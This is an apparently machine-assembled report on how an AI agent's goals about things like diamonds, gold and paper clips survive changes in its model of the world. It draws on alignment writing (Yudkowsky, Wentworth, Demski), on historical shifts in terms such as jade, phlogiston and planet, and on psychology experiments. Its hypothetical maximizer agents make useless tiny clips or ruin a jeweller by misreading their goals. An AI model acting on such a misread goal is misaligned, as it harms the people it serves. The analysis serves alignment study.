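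Yudkowsky starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its sensory input. Each explanation is an arbitrary program that predicts the input, and no general rule exists for finding the diamonds in such a program. Yudkowsky therefore imagines a restricted agent, AIXI-atomic, that considers only universes composed of the indivisible atoms of classical physics. This agent can count the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours in every universe it considers.

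This agent then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. It can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allows for that. The simplest hypothesis that fits the results is that an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent will try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer. Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious what the agent would do, but there is no reason to expect many diamonds.

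He describes such an agent as one that cares only about fundamental carbon, and a little arithmetic shows why the description fits. Take a different agent, one that does believe in quarks but whose utility function gives the same number, c, to every universe that contains them. If it gives a probability of p to a universe of indivisible atoms, the expected utility of any action is

p × (diamonds expected if atoms are indivisible) + (1 − p) × c.

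The second part is the same whatever the agent does, so the first part decides every choice, even if p is one in a billion, and the agent would behave exactly like AIXI-atomic. Leaving the real universe out of an agent's utility function thus has the same effect on its behavior as leaving it out of its beliefs. An artifact term would give no better protection, because if AIXI-atomic counted paper clips made of indivisible iron atoms, it would also neglect the paper clips in the real world.

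To avoid this, the agent has to find whatever corresponds to carbon in its new model, even though its builders could not know how that model would represent it. Arbital lists several ways to attempt this. The agent could search its model for things that fit a description, such as having six of one kind of part and binding to four similar things in a tetrahedral pattern. It could look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. It could also ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in the new model, and the same problem could arise if it had defined them as things made of carbon atoms. Yudkowsky had no formula for rebinding when he wrote the entry.

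A commenter on the page suspects that the difficulty comes from the example, since nobody sensible would write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it. An agent that had learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could repeat the learning process after a change in physics. This reply is fair for ordinary diamonds, and it amounts to recommending a form of deference. But it doesn't help in cases that past experience doesn't settle.

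Carbon-14 is such a case. It forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon-12 but has two more neutrons. An agent that didn't know about neutrons had no attitude towards them, so its old goal doesn't determine whether diamonds made of carbon-14 count. The agent decides that they do if it rebinds "carbon" to "nuclei with six protons", and that they don't if it rebinds the term to "nuclei with six protons and six neutrons". Both definitions fit everything it previously called carbon, apart from traces of other isotopes that it couldn't have noticed. This is why Yudkowsky calls such a choice value-laden. He suggests splitting the task so that the agent first makes sure it still values carbon-12, then handles the doubtful cases separately, perhaps by asking.

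### What a thing is made of

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default for the easy part of this task: if X turns out to consist of Y, an agent should value Y as it valued X. Suppose people valued warmth in the outside world for its own sake, and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. According to the essay, they should conclude that warm water still has everything they cared about and that they now know what heat consists of, rather than despair because heat is not a basic feature of the universe.

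The essay presents this rule as advice, and a person could reject it without being inconsistent. Someone who stopped valuing warmth would be just as consistent as someone who went on to value moving particles. Builders therefore can't expect an agent to adopt it merely because the agent is intelligent.

The essay uses a sock as an even plainer example than heat. Nobody who learns that a sock is only woven threads concludes that there are no socks. The rule works the same way for a paper clip if Y is the steel in its looped arrangement, not steel in general. But on some accounts of artifact kinds, an object's kind depends partly on who made it and why, which are not facts about what it consists of. On those accounts, the rule covers a gold bar more fully than it covers a paper clip.

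The rule is harder to apply when X turns out to be two things. For example, people might value "heat" in both fireplaces and chili peppers, then discover that the two have little in common. Arbital says that by default people could keep valuing both, but that the discovery might change how they feel about one of them. The essay gives no procedure for deciding between these outcomes.

It does distinguish a value from a mistaken theory about that value. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Someone who had decided that caloric was what made warmth good should go back to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory, rather than look for the most similar fluid in modern physics. Similarly, if the builders of 1900 had told the gold agent to collect "indivisible atoms of gold", it would do better to go back to the samples than to look for something indivisible.

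### Values that depend on unobserved things

The corridor agent, the diamond maximizer and people who care about warmth all value something they infer rather than observe directly. Statisticians call this a latent variable. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values depend on latent variables in people's models of the world. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are examples, since the eye receives only light.

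People also care about the true values of these variables, not only their own estimates. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even though they will never find out. But the variable exists only in that person's model. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that adopts the person's model will make bad predictions, but one that uses its own model will have no input for the person's utility function.

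In 1900, whatever made the samples gold was a latent variable in the builders' model, and so was the purpose for which someone had bent a piece of wire into a paper clip. The agent has to look for the first in the structure of matter and the second in people's minds. Wentworth is optimistic about "tree" because it names a repeating pattern, so even an alien would find that examining one tree helps it predict others. The same is true of gold, and also of paper clips, at least while factories make them by the million.

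A commenter on the essay objects to imposing any general translation from outside. The commenter argues that people constantly revise their picture of the world and have views about how to do it well, so an AI working for someone should learn which revisions that person would endorse. This seems right for ghosts and carbon-14, since mathematics could not establish what someone would want instead. But the AI would still need an initial translation, if only to find the person.

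### When translation has a guarantee

Wentworth and David Lorell later worked on the mathematical side of the question in *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses.

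Each agent's variable must satisfy mediation, meaning that once you know the variable, X₁ gives you no more information about X₂. Alice gets her guarantee if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy, meaning that she could work it out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container. You can work out the temperature from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once you know it, the motions in one portion give you almost no information about those in a distant one.

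The proof first assumes that Alice can work out her variable from either part. Her variable is then information that the parts share, and Bob's variable must contain all such information to satisfy mediation. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, so Alice's variable can be a function of whatever Bob chooses only if she can compute it from each part alone.

Artifacts can meet both conditions for a natural latent. You can learn the design of a paper clip from either of two clips from the same box, and once you know the design, finding a flaw in one gives you little information about flaws in the other. The design is therefore roughly a natural latent over the two clips, as the element is over two halves of a pure gold nugget. The maker's purpose is not a natural latent over the clips, because a clip made to hold paper can look exactly like a copy made by someone who only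 liked the shape. Purpose might still be one over other observations, such as the factory's order book and its customers' behaviour. On this approach, an agent with a goal about intended function should keep track of the people who make and use artifacts as well as the artifacts themselves.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a scientist could use natural latents to check whether a concept will carry over to later theories. But the guarantee that it will carry over applies only to the parts of the world where the old theory's predictions were correct. For Newtonian mechanics, that includes slow bodies but not a probe that an agent accelerates to six tenths of the speed of light.

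Their theorems also allow for small errors, but they measure the errors on average. In one of their examples, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the process. After she has seen the second batch, only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the first result remain on average. Nearly all of this comes from coins that are almost fair, for which the uncertainty is close to a full bit. That hardly matters to someone who picks up coins at random, but an agent that benefited from ambiguous coins could make only those, and the average would then greatly understate the uncertainty.

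Condensation, a related theory by Sam Eisenstat, concerns whole systems of concepts. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, explains it in *Condensation* with the example of an information desk. Clerks keep their answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the clerks aim to keep the pile small. This favors notebooks that hold exactly what several answers have in common. Eisenstat proved that any two systems that come close to the ideal approximately correspond. However, the ideal isn't always attainable, and the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed.

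*Condensation and relevance* points out that both theories start by assuming that the agents share a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. In Demski's account of condensation, these variables are the questions the agent cares about. Whether an agent should keep a separate notebook for paper clips would then depend on whether anyone still asks about loose sheets of paper. An agent that only had to answer a metallurgist's questions might not need one, although it would surely keep a notebook for iron.

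Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, represent a person's ontology as a list of features, such as "the robot hand is holding the ball". To value a course of events, they multiply the strength of each feature by how much the person likes it, then add up the results. The AI can have a different list. It can still represent the person's values if a linear map expresses each human feature as a weighted sum of the AI's features and agrees with what the person believes on seeing the AI's behaviour. The condition is the same for natural kinds and artifacts. Lang and Forré want to interpret feedback from people whose ontology stays fixed, so they don't say what happens when those people learn that one of their features was really two.

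Decision theorists have studied how beliefs should change after an unforeseen discovery. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) discusses "reverse Bayesianism", a rule that Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø introduced in 2013. Under this rule, someone who thought gold twice as likely as pyrite would still think so after learning of a third yellow mineral. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) generalises the rule and distinguishes learning of new possibilities from learning to divide old ones more finely, as chemists did when they discovered isotopes. These rules concern only how likely things are, so an agent could follow them perfectly and still not know whether to value gold-198.

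In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an agent revises its model of causes and effects, which includes its utility as a special variable. The paper suggests that it is reasonable to assume the agent knows the value of that variable whatever else it observes. That may hold for someone who wants to feel content, but not for an agent that wants gold and has mistaken a warehouse full of pyrite for it.

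### Utility without fundamental physics

Most of these proposals start with a goal in one model and look for its counterpart in another. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski questions whether the goal has to depend on a complete model. He rejects what he calls reductive utility, the view that a rational agent's utility is a computable function of complete physical states of the world. On that view, if the world consists of quarks, a utility function about beauty must include a way to detect beauty in arrangements of quarks.

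Demski prefers an approach due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. Their agents assign probabilities and values to events, such as "this office has enough paper clips", and need not be able to describe a complete world. Tables and quarks have equal standing, since the agent infers both from its experience. The values only have to be consistent. If E and F can't both happen, the value of learning that one of them will happen is

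V(E or F) = [P(E)V(E) + P(F)V(F)] / [P(E) + P(F)].

If the paper-clip agent worked like this, discovering that atoms have parts would not change its goal. It could keep valuing events that involve paper clips and treat physics as further information about those events. The absence of artifacts from fundamental physics therefore gives much less reason to think that goals about artifacts are especially at risk.

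But the consistency rule barely constrains the new values when the agent divides an event it used to value as a whole. Suppose it gives "more clips get made" a value of 10, then realises that the clips might be too tiny to hold paper, and puts the chance of that at 1 per cent. It could value usable clips at 10.1 and tiny ones at 0.1, because 0.99 × 10.1 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 10. It could also value usable clips at 9 and tiny ones at 109, because 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 109 = 10. Both sets of values are consistent with the old one, but the second would lead the agent to start making tiny clips at once. The same arithmetic applies to gold and gold-198.

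A later reviewer of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* agrees that ontological change is a real problem, but finds only "some hint of a solution" in the Jeffrey–Bolker approach. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent states events and how it revises the values it assigns to them as it learns. The reviewer also thinks the approach is unnecessary, because a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism solves the problem while keeping utility functions, though with restrictions of its own.

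### How much does the choice of reading matter?

None of these methods fully determines how an agent should treat doubtful cases, so the following comparison illustrates how bad a wrong choice would be. The comparison is original to this report and uses simple numbers chosen for illustration.

Suppose an agent wants diamond and has a stock of natural carbon, in which about 1.1 per cent of the atoms are carbon-13 and nearly all the rest are carbon-12. It could turn the whole stock into diamond or remove the carbon-13 first. All carbon counts under the loose reading of its goal, while the strict reading counts an atom only if it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12. If the isotopes are randomly mixed, about 94.6 per cent (0.989⁵) of the atoms in diamond made from the whole stock meet the strict condition.

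Another agent wants paper clips and has 1,000 kg of steel. It could make a million clips of 1 g each. It could instead make eight million clips half as long, wide and thick, since each needs an eighth as much steel, but these are too weak to hold paper.

| Goal | What counts | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, from 100 units of carbon | All carbon | 100 (use everything) | 98.9 (remove carbon-13) |
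| | Only carbon-12 | 94.6 | 98.9 |
| Paper clips, from 1,000 kg of steel | Shape | 1 million (ordinary) | 8 million (half-size) |
| | Capacity to hold paper | 1 million | 0 |
| | Intended function | 1 million | 0, if the maker knows they are too weak |

An agent that chooses its plan on the wrong reading of "diamond" loses at most 4.3 per cent of what it could have had. The paper-clip agent loses everything if it goes by shape when capacity matters, and seven eighths if it goes by capacity when shape matters. Intended function gives the same ranking as capacity only because the maker knows that the small copies won't work. A maker who sincerely but wrongly expected them to hold paper could count all eight million as paper clips, since a clip that fails to hold paper can still be a clip.

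The gap between the readings also grows with the agent's skill. If the copies were a tenth of the size, there would be a billion of them. The diamond agent can't do anything similar, because a carbon atom can't be divided into smaller carbon atoms, and its stock contains only a little carbon-13.

Different examples reverse the result of these figures, which make the artifact goal look far more fragile. Suppose an agent has to collect as much as it can of a green stone, and the samples turn out to belong to two minerals in equal numbers. Jade also turned out to be two minerals, though the split was less even. The agent has machinery for only one of two quarries, and each quarry holds 1,000 tonnes of a different one of the minerals. If only one mineral counts as the green stone, its quarry scores 1,000 and the other scores 0. An agent that picks the wrong reading therefore gets nothing, even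 though the term was supposed to stand for a natural kind.

Suppose an agent has to make screws to a published standard that sets every dimension, within a tolerance, and a minimum strength. From 1,000 kg of steel it can make 200,000 screws of 5 g each, or 1.6 million half-size copies. The copies have the wrong dimensions and fail the strength test, and nobody who knew the standard could make them intending to meet it. On all three readings, therefore, the first option produces 200,000 screws and the second produces none.

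The harm from a wrong reading thus depends on how many doubtful cases the agent can produce and how easily. Whether the term is a natural-kind term or an artifact term doesn't determine this. Chemical elements give rise to few doubtful cases because there are large gaps between them. The standard creates a similar gap between the screw and other objects, but only while the agent uses the same edition.

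## Historical cases of terms under changing science and practice

The green stone and the screws are hypothetical examples, but discoveries and inventions have put the extension of many real terms in doubt. None of these cases involves an artificial agent, but in each we can ask what someone pursuing the thing under its old name would have had to do differently.

### Lead, chlorine and isotopes

Chemists in 1900 told the elements apart largely by atomic weight, and generally assumed that all atoms of one element are identical. Schloeder describes what happened when this assumption failed in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*. In 1913 Frederick Soddy reported that ten places in the periodic table held more than forty substances. Those in the same place differed in weight, but no chemical process could separate them. One of them was Radium G, the end product of radium's decay. Its calculated weight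 was 206.0, while the accepted weight of lead was 207.1, but chemically it behaved just like lead. Soddy thought it should count as lead. His colleague Alexander Russell thought it was a different element that chemists couldn't separate from lead.

In 1916 the chemist Friedrich Paneth argued for defining an element by its atomic number, which is the charge of its nucleus. Atoms with the same charge but different weights (isotopes) undergo the same reactions. Hendry (2006) recounts in *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds* that the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry proposed a new definition in 1923 to account for isotopes. The old atomic weights had turned out to be averages for mixtures of isotopes. Chlorine's weight of about 35.5, for example, is the average for a mixture of 76 per cent chlorine-35 and 24 per cent chlorine-37, and no chlorine atom has that weight.

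A plumber who wanted lead could ignore the debate over isotopes. An agent told to stockpile pure chlorine could ignore it too, but only because chemists decided to count all isotopes of chlorine as one element. In the 1930s Ida Noddack pointed out that electrolysis can separate the isotopes of hydrogen, and proposed a system of about 260 "isotope-elements". If chemists had adopted it, the agent's whole stock would have counted as a mixture, and the agent would have had to separate the chlorine atoms by mass.

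Hendry argues that when chemists discovered nuclear charge, they learned what their names for the elements had referred to all along. In the 1780s Antoine Lavoisier used these names for substances that survive chemical change, form part of other substances and explain how those substances behave. Nuclear charge almost entirely determines chemical behaviour. Atomic weight matters very little, since reactions with chlorine-37 are slower than those with chlorine-35 by a factor of only about 1.01. So the way Lavoisier meant these names already picked out elements by nuclear charge, more than a century before anyone knew of it. His methods of preparing hydrogen also collected any atom with one proton, whatever its weight.

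LaPorte, by contrast, thinks such rulings are partly decisions, and he supports this with a thought experiment. Some chemists who trained before the discovery of isotopes travel to a planet whose rivers contain heavy water. Fish from Earth soon die in it, and the chemists conclude that it isn't water. Meanwhile, their colleagues at home discover isotopes and rule that heavy water is water. According to LaPorte, neither group has made a mistake. Hendry replies that hydrogen is "a monster, not a paradigm". An extra neutron makes little difference to a heavier atom, but it doubles the weight of a hydrogen nucleus, which is why heavy water slows some processes in the body by a factor of six or seven.

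Schloeder goes further than LaPorte and treats the episode as evidence against the causal-historical theory itself. If "lead" already referred to everything with 82 protons, then Radium G was lead, and chemists who adopted Russell's usage for convenience would have been rejecting a truth. One would expect them to have worried about this, but Schloeder finds no published dispute over what lead "really" was, and for about a decade chemists used both ways of speaking interchangeably.

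This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Hendry reports a prolonged debate about the new definition. Some chemists objected that nuclear charge was a physicist's property with little relevance to chemistry. They were arguing about which similarity mattered for chemical purposes, and on Hendry's account that similarity fixes the reference. Scholars also disagree about how deep the change went. Brad Wray counts it as a scientific revolution in Kuhn's later sense, which Scerri (2022) denies in *A new response to Wray and an attempt to widen the conversation*.

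Hendry's argument helps the gold agent, since builders who knew the chemistry of 1900 would have shared Lavoisier's intentions. He allows that an element's name may have had a partly indeterminate extension for people who used it without those intentions. Even if the builders' word "gold" definitely covers gold-198, they may not want any of it. Putnam faced a similar question about whether iron of a single isotope is the same substance as ordinary iron. *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's* (Hacking 2007) quotes his answer that "it may depend on our interests."

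### Jade

An agent with a goal about jade would have had more trouble, partly because it is hard to say what the original samples were. In the sixteenth century the Spanish learned of a stone that people in Mesoamerica wore as a cure for colic, and called it *piedra de la yjada*, "stone of the loin". According to the American Museum of Natural History's *"Jade" By Any Other Name*, a French misprint turned this into *le jade*. By the mid-seventeenth century the American supply had stopped. Europeans forgot the stone and gave its name to the material of carvings arriving from China.

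Traditional Chinese jade was nephrite. After British and French troops looted Beijing's Summer Palace in 1860, many more Chinese carvings reached Europe, according to *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle*. In 1863 the French chemist Damour found that some of the greenest stones differed chemically from nephrite, and he named their material jadeite. In 1881 he found that the original American stone was jadeite too.

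A collector who used "jade" for whatever stone the first samples were should therefore have stopped counting nephrite as jade, and one who used it for the usual stone of Chinese carvings should have excluded jadeite, including the emerald-green "imperial" pieces that fetch the highest prices. In practice, people kept the word for both. Barnes (2018) points out in *Understanding Chinese jade in a world context* that nephrite is strictly a rock, whereas jadeite is a mineral that forms a rock called jadeitite.

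LaPorte uses jade against Putnam. In his account, as summarised in Metapsychology's review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, Chinese speakers encountered a stone that resembled their jade but had a different structure, much like the liquid on Twin Earth. After some debate, they extended their word for jade to it. He also contrasts "topaz" with "ruby". Jewellers extended "topaz" from yellow stones to blue ones of the same composition, but they did not extend "ruby" to blue stones with a ruby's composition, which they call sapphires.

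The Chinese evidence fits this account less well than the European evidence. The Chinese word is *yu*, which Barnes says means something like "valuable stone". Of 268 Neolithic objects that archaeologists had classed as *yu*, 204 were nephrite and the rest were made of 21 other materials. The geologist Wen Guang, however, held that the word originally had a much narrower sense. Chinese speakers also had a separate name for the Burmese stone, *fei cui*. The *Jade Guide* (2026) from CIBJO, the world confederation of jewellers, dates this use of the name to 1719, long before the stone began arriving in quantity in 1784. If *yu* already covered so many materials, its speakers may never have had to decide whether the new stone shared the old one's nature.

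The definition of jade is still changing. According to *Jade*, an entry in the Gemological Institute of America's encyclopedia, the word also covers a third mineral, green omphacite, under certain conditions. In 2016 Hong Kong adopted *fei cui* as the name for rock made of the minerals jadeite, omphacite or kosmochlor, or any mixture of them. Some traders prefer to name each mineral separately, and CIBJO accepts both practices as fair. It notes that analysing such rocks without damaging them can cost too much for cheap pieces. An agent told to buy jade would need to know who wanted it and what they planned to do with it.

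### Phlogiston

Eighteenth-century chemists thought anything that burns gives off a substance called phlogiston. On this theory, a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air has absorbed all the phlogiston it can hold. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned brilliantly. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it contained less phlogiston than ordinary air and could therefore absorb more.

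The gas was oxygen, which burning consumes. The philosopher Philip Kitcher grants that phlogiston chemists could at first account for the evidence about as well as Lavoisier could. But as *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* explains, he thinks they couldn't account for the evidence about weight that built up in the 1780s. The combined products of burning weigh more than the fuel did.

Priestley had bottles of the gas he called dephlogisticated air, but he explained the term by a substance that doesn't exist. It therefore seems wrong to say either that the term referred to nothing or that it simply referred to oxygen. Kitcher judged each use separately. When Priestley described how he felt after breathing dephlogisticated air, he was talking about the oxygen he had breathed. When he used the term to mean air without the substance that burning was thought to give off, it referred to nothing.

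Suppose someone in 1775 had told an agent to bottle as much dephlogisticated air as it could, and had taught it Priestley's recipe. The agent could have kept filling bottles after chemists abandoned the phlogiston theory. *Reference natural kinds and elements* notes that "dephlogisticated air" translated almost exactly as "oxygen", although "dephlogisticated" by itself had no equivalent in the new chemistry. An agent told to take the phlogiston out of the air in a sickroom would have had to rely on the instruction's purpose, presumably to help someone breathe.

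Kitcher's solution works only if something determines how a given use of a term gets its reference. Priestley may often have had both the gas in the bottle and the theory in mind. A goal written down once for all circumstances seems especially hard to classify.

Even "phlogiston" may sometimes have referred to something real. Some chemists identified it with the inflammable gas that metals give off in acid, which is hydrogen. Hricko argues that a term's reference depends on the operations scientists perform, and that "phlogiston" therefore sometimes referred to hydrogen. Hricko rejects the suggestion that it sometimes referred to free electrons, because that reads later physics into the past. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) likewise accepts that some central terms of phlogiston theory referred. An agent told to collect phlogiston might therefore have been able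 to collect something real, depending on who had taught it the word.

### Planets

The ancient Greeks counted as planets the lights that wander among the fixed stars, including the Sun and the Moon but not the Earth. Astronomers who accepted Copernicus's theory counted the Earth as a planet, but not the Sun or the Moon. Astronomers also counted Ceres as a planet for several decades after its discovery in 1801, then stopped when they found many similar bodies in nearby orbits.

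Pluto also lost its status as a planet. In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, a body of about Pluto's size, and the International Astronomical Union had to decide whether Eris was a planet. In August 2006 a committee proposed a definition that would have produced twelve planets, including Pluto, its moon Charon, Ceres and Eris. Members objected, and later that month they voted for a stricter definition, under which a planet must orbit the Sun, be nearly round because of its own gravity, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the third condition, so eight planets remained.

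The discovery of Eris made it urgent to decide what counts as a planet, but didn't settle the question. An agent with the goal of sending a probe to every planet would have had only Pluto left to reach before the 2006 vote. Under the committee's proposal, it would have had four bodies left. Under the definition that passed, it had already met its goal in 1989, when Voyager 2 flew past Neptune.

NASA had launched New Horizons, a probe to Pluto, seven months before the vote. The mission continued, and the probe arrived in 2015. The scientists wanted to know about Pluto, so they didn't need to change their plans when it stopped being classified as a planet. An agent whose goal was defined only by the word "planet" might have abandoned the mission.

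### Computers, paper clips and snuffers

Until the 1940s a computer was usually a person. Observatories and aircraft laboratories employed computers, many of them women, to work through long calculations by hand. The word meant someone who computes, so it worked like Putnam's "hunter" and wasn't yet an artifact term. Electronic machines then took over the work, and the name passed to them. The uses of the machines have since changed too, and many people own a computer on which they never knowingly calculate anything.

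Suppose the director of an observatory in 1930 told an agent to supply the observatory with as many computers as possible. If the agent kept to the word's 1930 extension, it would still be recruiting people to do calculations. If it went by function, it would have switched to machines around the 1950s, as the director would probably have wanted. An agent that followed usage would have made the same switch, but would have gone wrong later, when people began to apply the word to machines built for games. If the director had wanted to give people jobs, however, the agent that kept recruiting people would have served him best.

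The paper clip changed much less. In 1867 Samuel Fay patented a bent wire in the United States that fastened tickets to cloth and could also hold papers together. Inventors tried dozens of other shapes over the next few decades. Nobody seems to have patented the familiar double loop, known as the Gem, but William Middlebrook patented a machine for making it in 1899. Manufacturers later introduced coloured coatings and plastic clips. Throughout, people used the term for small things that grip a few sheets without piercing them.

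An agent with an exact specification of Fay's fastener would have kept the same goal, but would now be making fasteners that only collectors want. If its goal had instead specified the fastener's function, it would have changed its machinery several times without changing its goal. Neither agent would have needed to keep up with physics. Physicists developed relativity and quantum mechanics and discovered the atomic nucleus while the paper clip was settling into its present form, and none of this affected what counted as a paper clip.

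New uses did little to change how people applied the term either. During the German occupation, Norwegians wore paper clips on their lapels as a sign of solidarity. Those clips held no paper, but people still called them paper clips, as a theory based on the maker's intention would predict.

A term's usual meaning can change when a practice ends, as happened with "snuffers". In 1800 a household that burned candles needed snuffers, which were scissors for trimming the charred end of a wick, with a small box on the blade. In the 1820s candle-makers began to use plaited wicks, which curl over in the flame and burn away. People gradually stopped trimming candles and no longer needed the scissors. Today a "candle snuffer" is usually a small cone on a handle that puts the flame out.

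The old term still applies to the scissors once used to trim candle wicks, and museums still label them correctly as snuffers. An agent told in 1800 to make snuffers could have kept making these scissors forever, with a determinate goal that was no longer useful to anyone. If it had followed changes in usage instead, it would have ended up making a tool for putting candles out.

### Diamonds from a laboratory

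Where a thing came from seems to matter more to artifact kinds than to natural kinds, but diamond is hard to fit into this pattern. Researchers at General Electric made diamonds in a high-pressure machine in 1954. For decades most manufactured diamonds were used in saws and drills. By the 2010s producers could grow stones good enough for rings, with the same carbon structure as mined diamonds. Laboratories can tell the two apart by traces of how they grew, but a jeweller can't by eye.

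Since 1956 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, had defined a diamond as a natural mineral of crystallised carbon. In July 2018 it deleted the word "natural". It reasoned that laboratory-grown stones are diamonds because they have essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties as mined ones. We would expect this on the causal-historical theory, since they share the nature of the old samples.

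But the Commission requires sellers who advertise such a stone as a diamond to add a term such as "laboratory-grown", so that buyers aren't misled about where it came from. In 2019 the Commission sent warning letters to eight companies about their advertisements. The trade also still sorts stones by origin. CIBJO defines a synthetic stone as an artificial product with essentially the same composition, properties and structure as its natural counterpart, so only their origin distinguishes them. In 2025 the Gemological Institute of America announced that it would stop using the colour and clarity grades of mined diamonds for laboratory-grown ones.

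Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer, which counts carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, could meet its goal by building a factory to make synthetic diamonds. An agent working for a jeweller who sells mined stones might ruin him by doing the same. More research into the structure of diamond would not help this agent, because everyone already agrees about the structure. The agent has to find out whether the jeweller cares where the diamonds come from.

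### Comparing the cases

The table gives the main source of each change and its result.

| Term | Source of change | Result | What someone pursuing it had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, chlorine | Theory | Kept | Nothing, for ordinary purposes |
| Jade | Theory, then trade practice | Split, with one name for both stones | Find out which stone the buyer wants |
| Phlogiston | Theory | Failed, except perhaps where it meant hydrogen | Return to the purpose behind the goal |
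| Dephlogisticated air | Theory | Kept for the gas in the bottle, failed for air without phlogiston | Go on filling the same bottles |
| Planet | Theory and technology, then a vote | Shifted | Drop Pluto |
| Diamond | Technology | Kept in the official definition, split in the trade | Find out whether origin matters |
| Computer | Technology | Shifted | Buy machines instead of hiring people |
| Paper clip | Technology | Kept | Change the shape and material |
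| Snuffers | Technology, which ended a practice | Shifted after the old use lapsed | Stop, or make a different tool |

None of the three artifact terms changed because of a new theory of matter, but two shifted when people's practices changed. Technology also affected the natural-kind terms, as diamond shows. These cases count against the idea that new physics is the main threat to goals about artifacts, but they don't show that those goals are safe.

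The table can't show how often each result occurs, because most of its terms are famous for something odd that happened to them, and "snuffers" was included because its practice ended. "Copper" and "spoon" had little trouble over the same period, and few philosophers have written about them. A fair comparison would need a random sample of both natural-kind and artifact terms.

People also settled many of these cases by negotiation. Astronomers rejected one definition before they accepted another, and CIBJO produced its guide after three years of presentations and discussions at its congresses. CIBJO could leave the main question open because traders in different regions can each keep their own usage. An agent working alone may have nobody to consult, and it must still decide how to treat the next stone.

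## Experiments on how people apply the two sorts of term

Psychologists and experimental philosophers present individual people with cases similar to those of jade and planets, which traders and astronomers argued about for years, and record their answers. They can change one feature of a case while keeping the rest the same, which is impossible with a historical episode. But most of their studies examine only natural-kind terms or only artifact terms, so comparing the two usually requires combining experiments that used different questions.

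### Raccoons and coffeepots

In work published in 1989, the psychologist Frank Keil directly compared how children apply natural-kind and artifact terms. He told children that doctors had dyed a raccoon's fur, given it a white stripe and sewn a sac of smelly stuff into its body, so that it looked just like a skunk. Most of the youngest children, who were about five, said it was now a skunk, but most nine- and ten-year-olds said it was still a raccoon. In a matching story, someone rebuilt a coffeepot as a bird feeder, and children of all ages agreed that it had become a bird feeder.

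Adults respond much as the older children do. Kelemen and Carey report in *The Essence of Artifacts* that Keil found adults would not call an animal a skunk if its looks and smelly spray came from plastic surgery or a mistaken injection.

Keil's stories are not quite parallel, so his result is weaker evidence of a difference between the two sorts of term than it looks. The doctors changed the raccoon's surface but not whatever people think makes it a raccoon, while the person who rebuilt the coffeepot also gave it a new purpose. If an artifact's kind depends on the intention behind it, the coffeepot story changed the deep cause as well as the surface. A closer match would be a coffeepot that a fire happened to melt into the shape of a bird feeder. Keil's stories show that people care less about what an artifact is made of, but not that they ignore everything hidden about it.

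The result matters for an agent that has to keep a stock of something. A silver-plated gold bar is still gold, but if someone straightens a paper clip and sharpens it into a needle, most people would probably say it is now a needle. The paper-clip agent can therefore lose part of its stock when other people reshape the clips, even if nobody's theory of the world has changed.

### How much of "water" is H2O

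*Water Is Not H2O* (Malt, 1994) describes four experiments with 159 undergraduates on whether people call a liquid "water" because of how much H2O they think it contains. The students judged tea to be 91 per cent H2O and salt water 83 per cent, so no minimum percentage could count salt water as water and exclude tea. Malt's other results suggested that a liquid's use, location and source also affect whether people consider it water.

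In *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025) repeated and extended this work in Italy, comparing laypeople with professional chemists. About 23 people in each group estimated how much H2O was in 47 liquids that Italians call water, and about as many did so for 47 similar liquids that Italians call something else. The table gives the mean estimate for each list, with the range of averages for individual liquids in brackets.

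| Group | Liquids called "water" | Other liquids |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 69% (46–82%) | 51% (26–82%) |
| Chemists | 96% (85–99.5%) | 68% (6–96%) |

Laypeople and chemists both gave higher estimates of H2O content for the liquids called water, but the ranges overlapped, even for the chemists. Other participants rated how typical each water was and how central it was to human life. These two ratings were strongly correlated (0.87 for laypeople and 0.80 for chemists). Typicality was not reliably related to estimated H2O content in either group, although the estimates slightly improved the prediction of the chemists' typicality ratings.

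The chemists did use "water" more strictly when a question drew their attention to composition. Both groups accepted sentences calling things like river water "a type of water", but the chemists were more willing to add that it is "only partly water".

The linguist Barbara Abbott objected to Malt's argument. She suggested that tea may really be water, in the sense of H2O with impurities, and that people call it "tea" because that name is more informative. If she is right, Malt measured which name people find most useful, and the extension of "water" could still depend on chemistry. This is a good objection to Malt's percentages, but it doesn't explain why centrality to human life predicts so well which waters seem typical.

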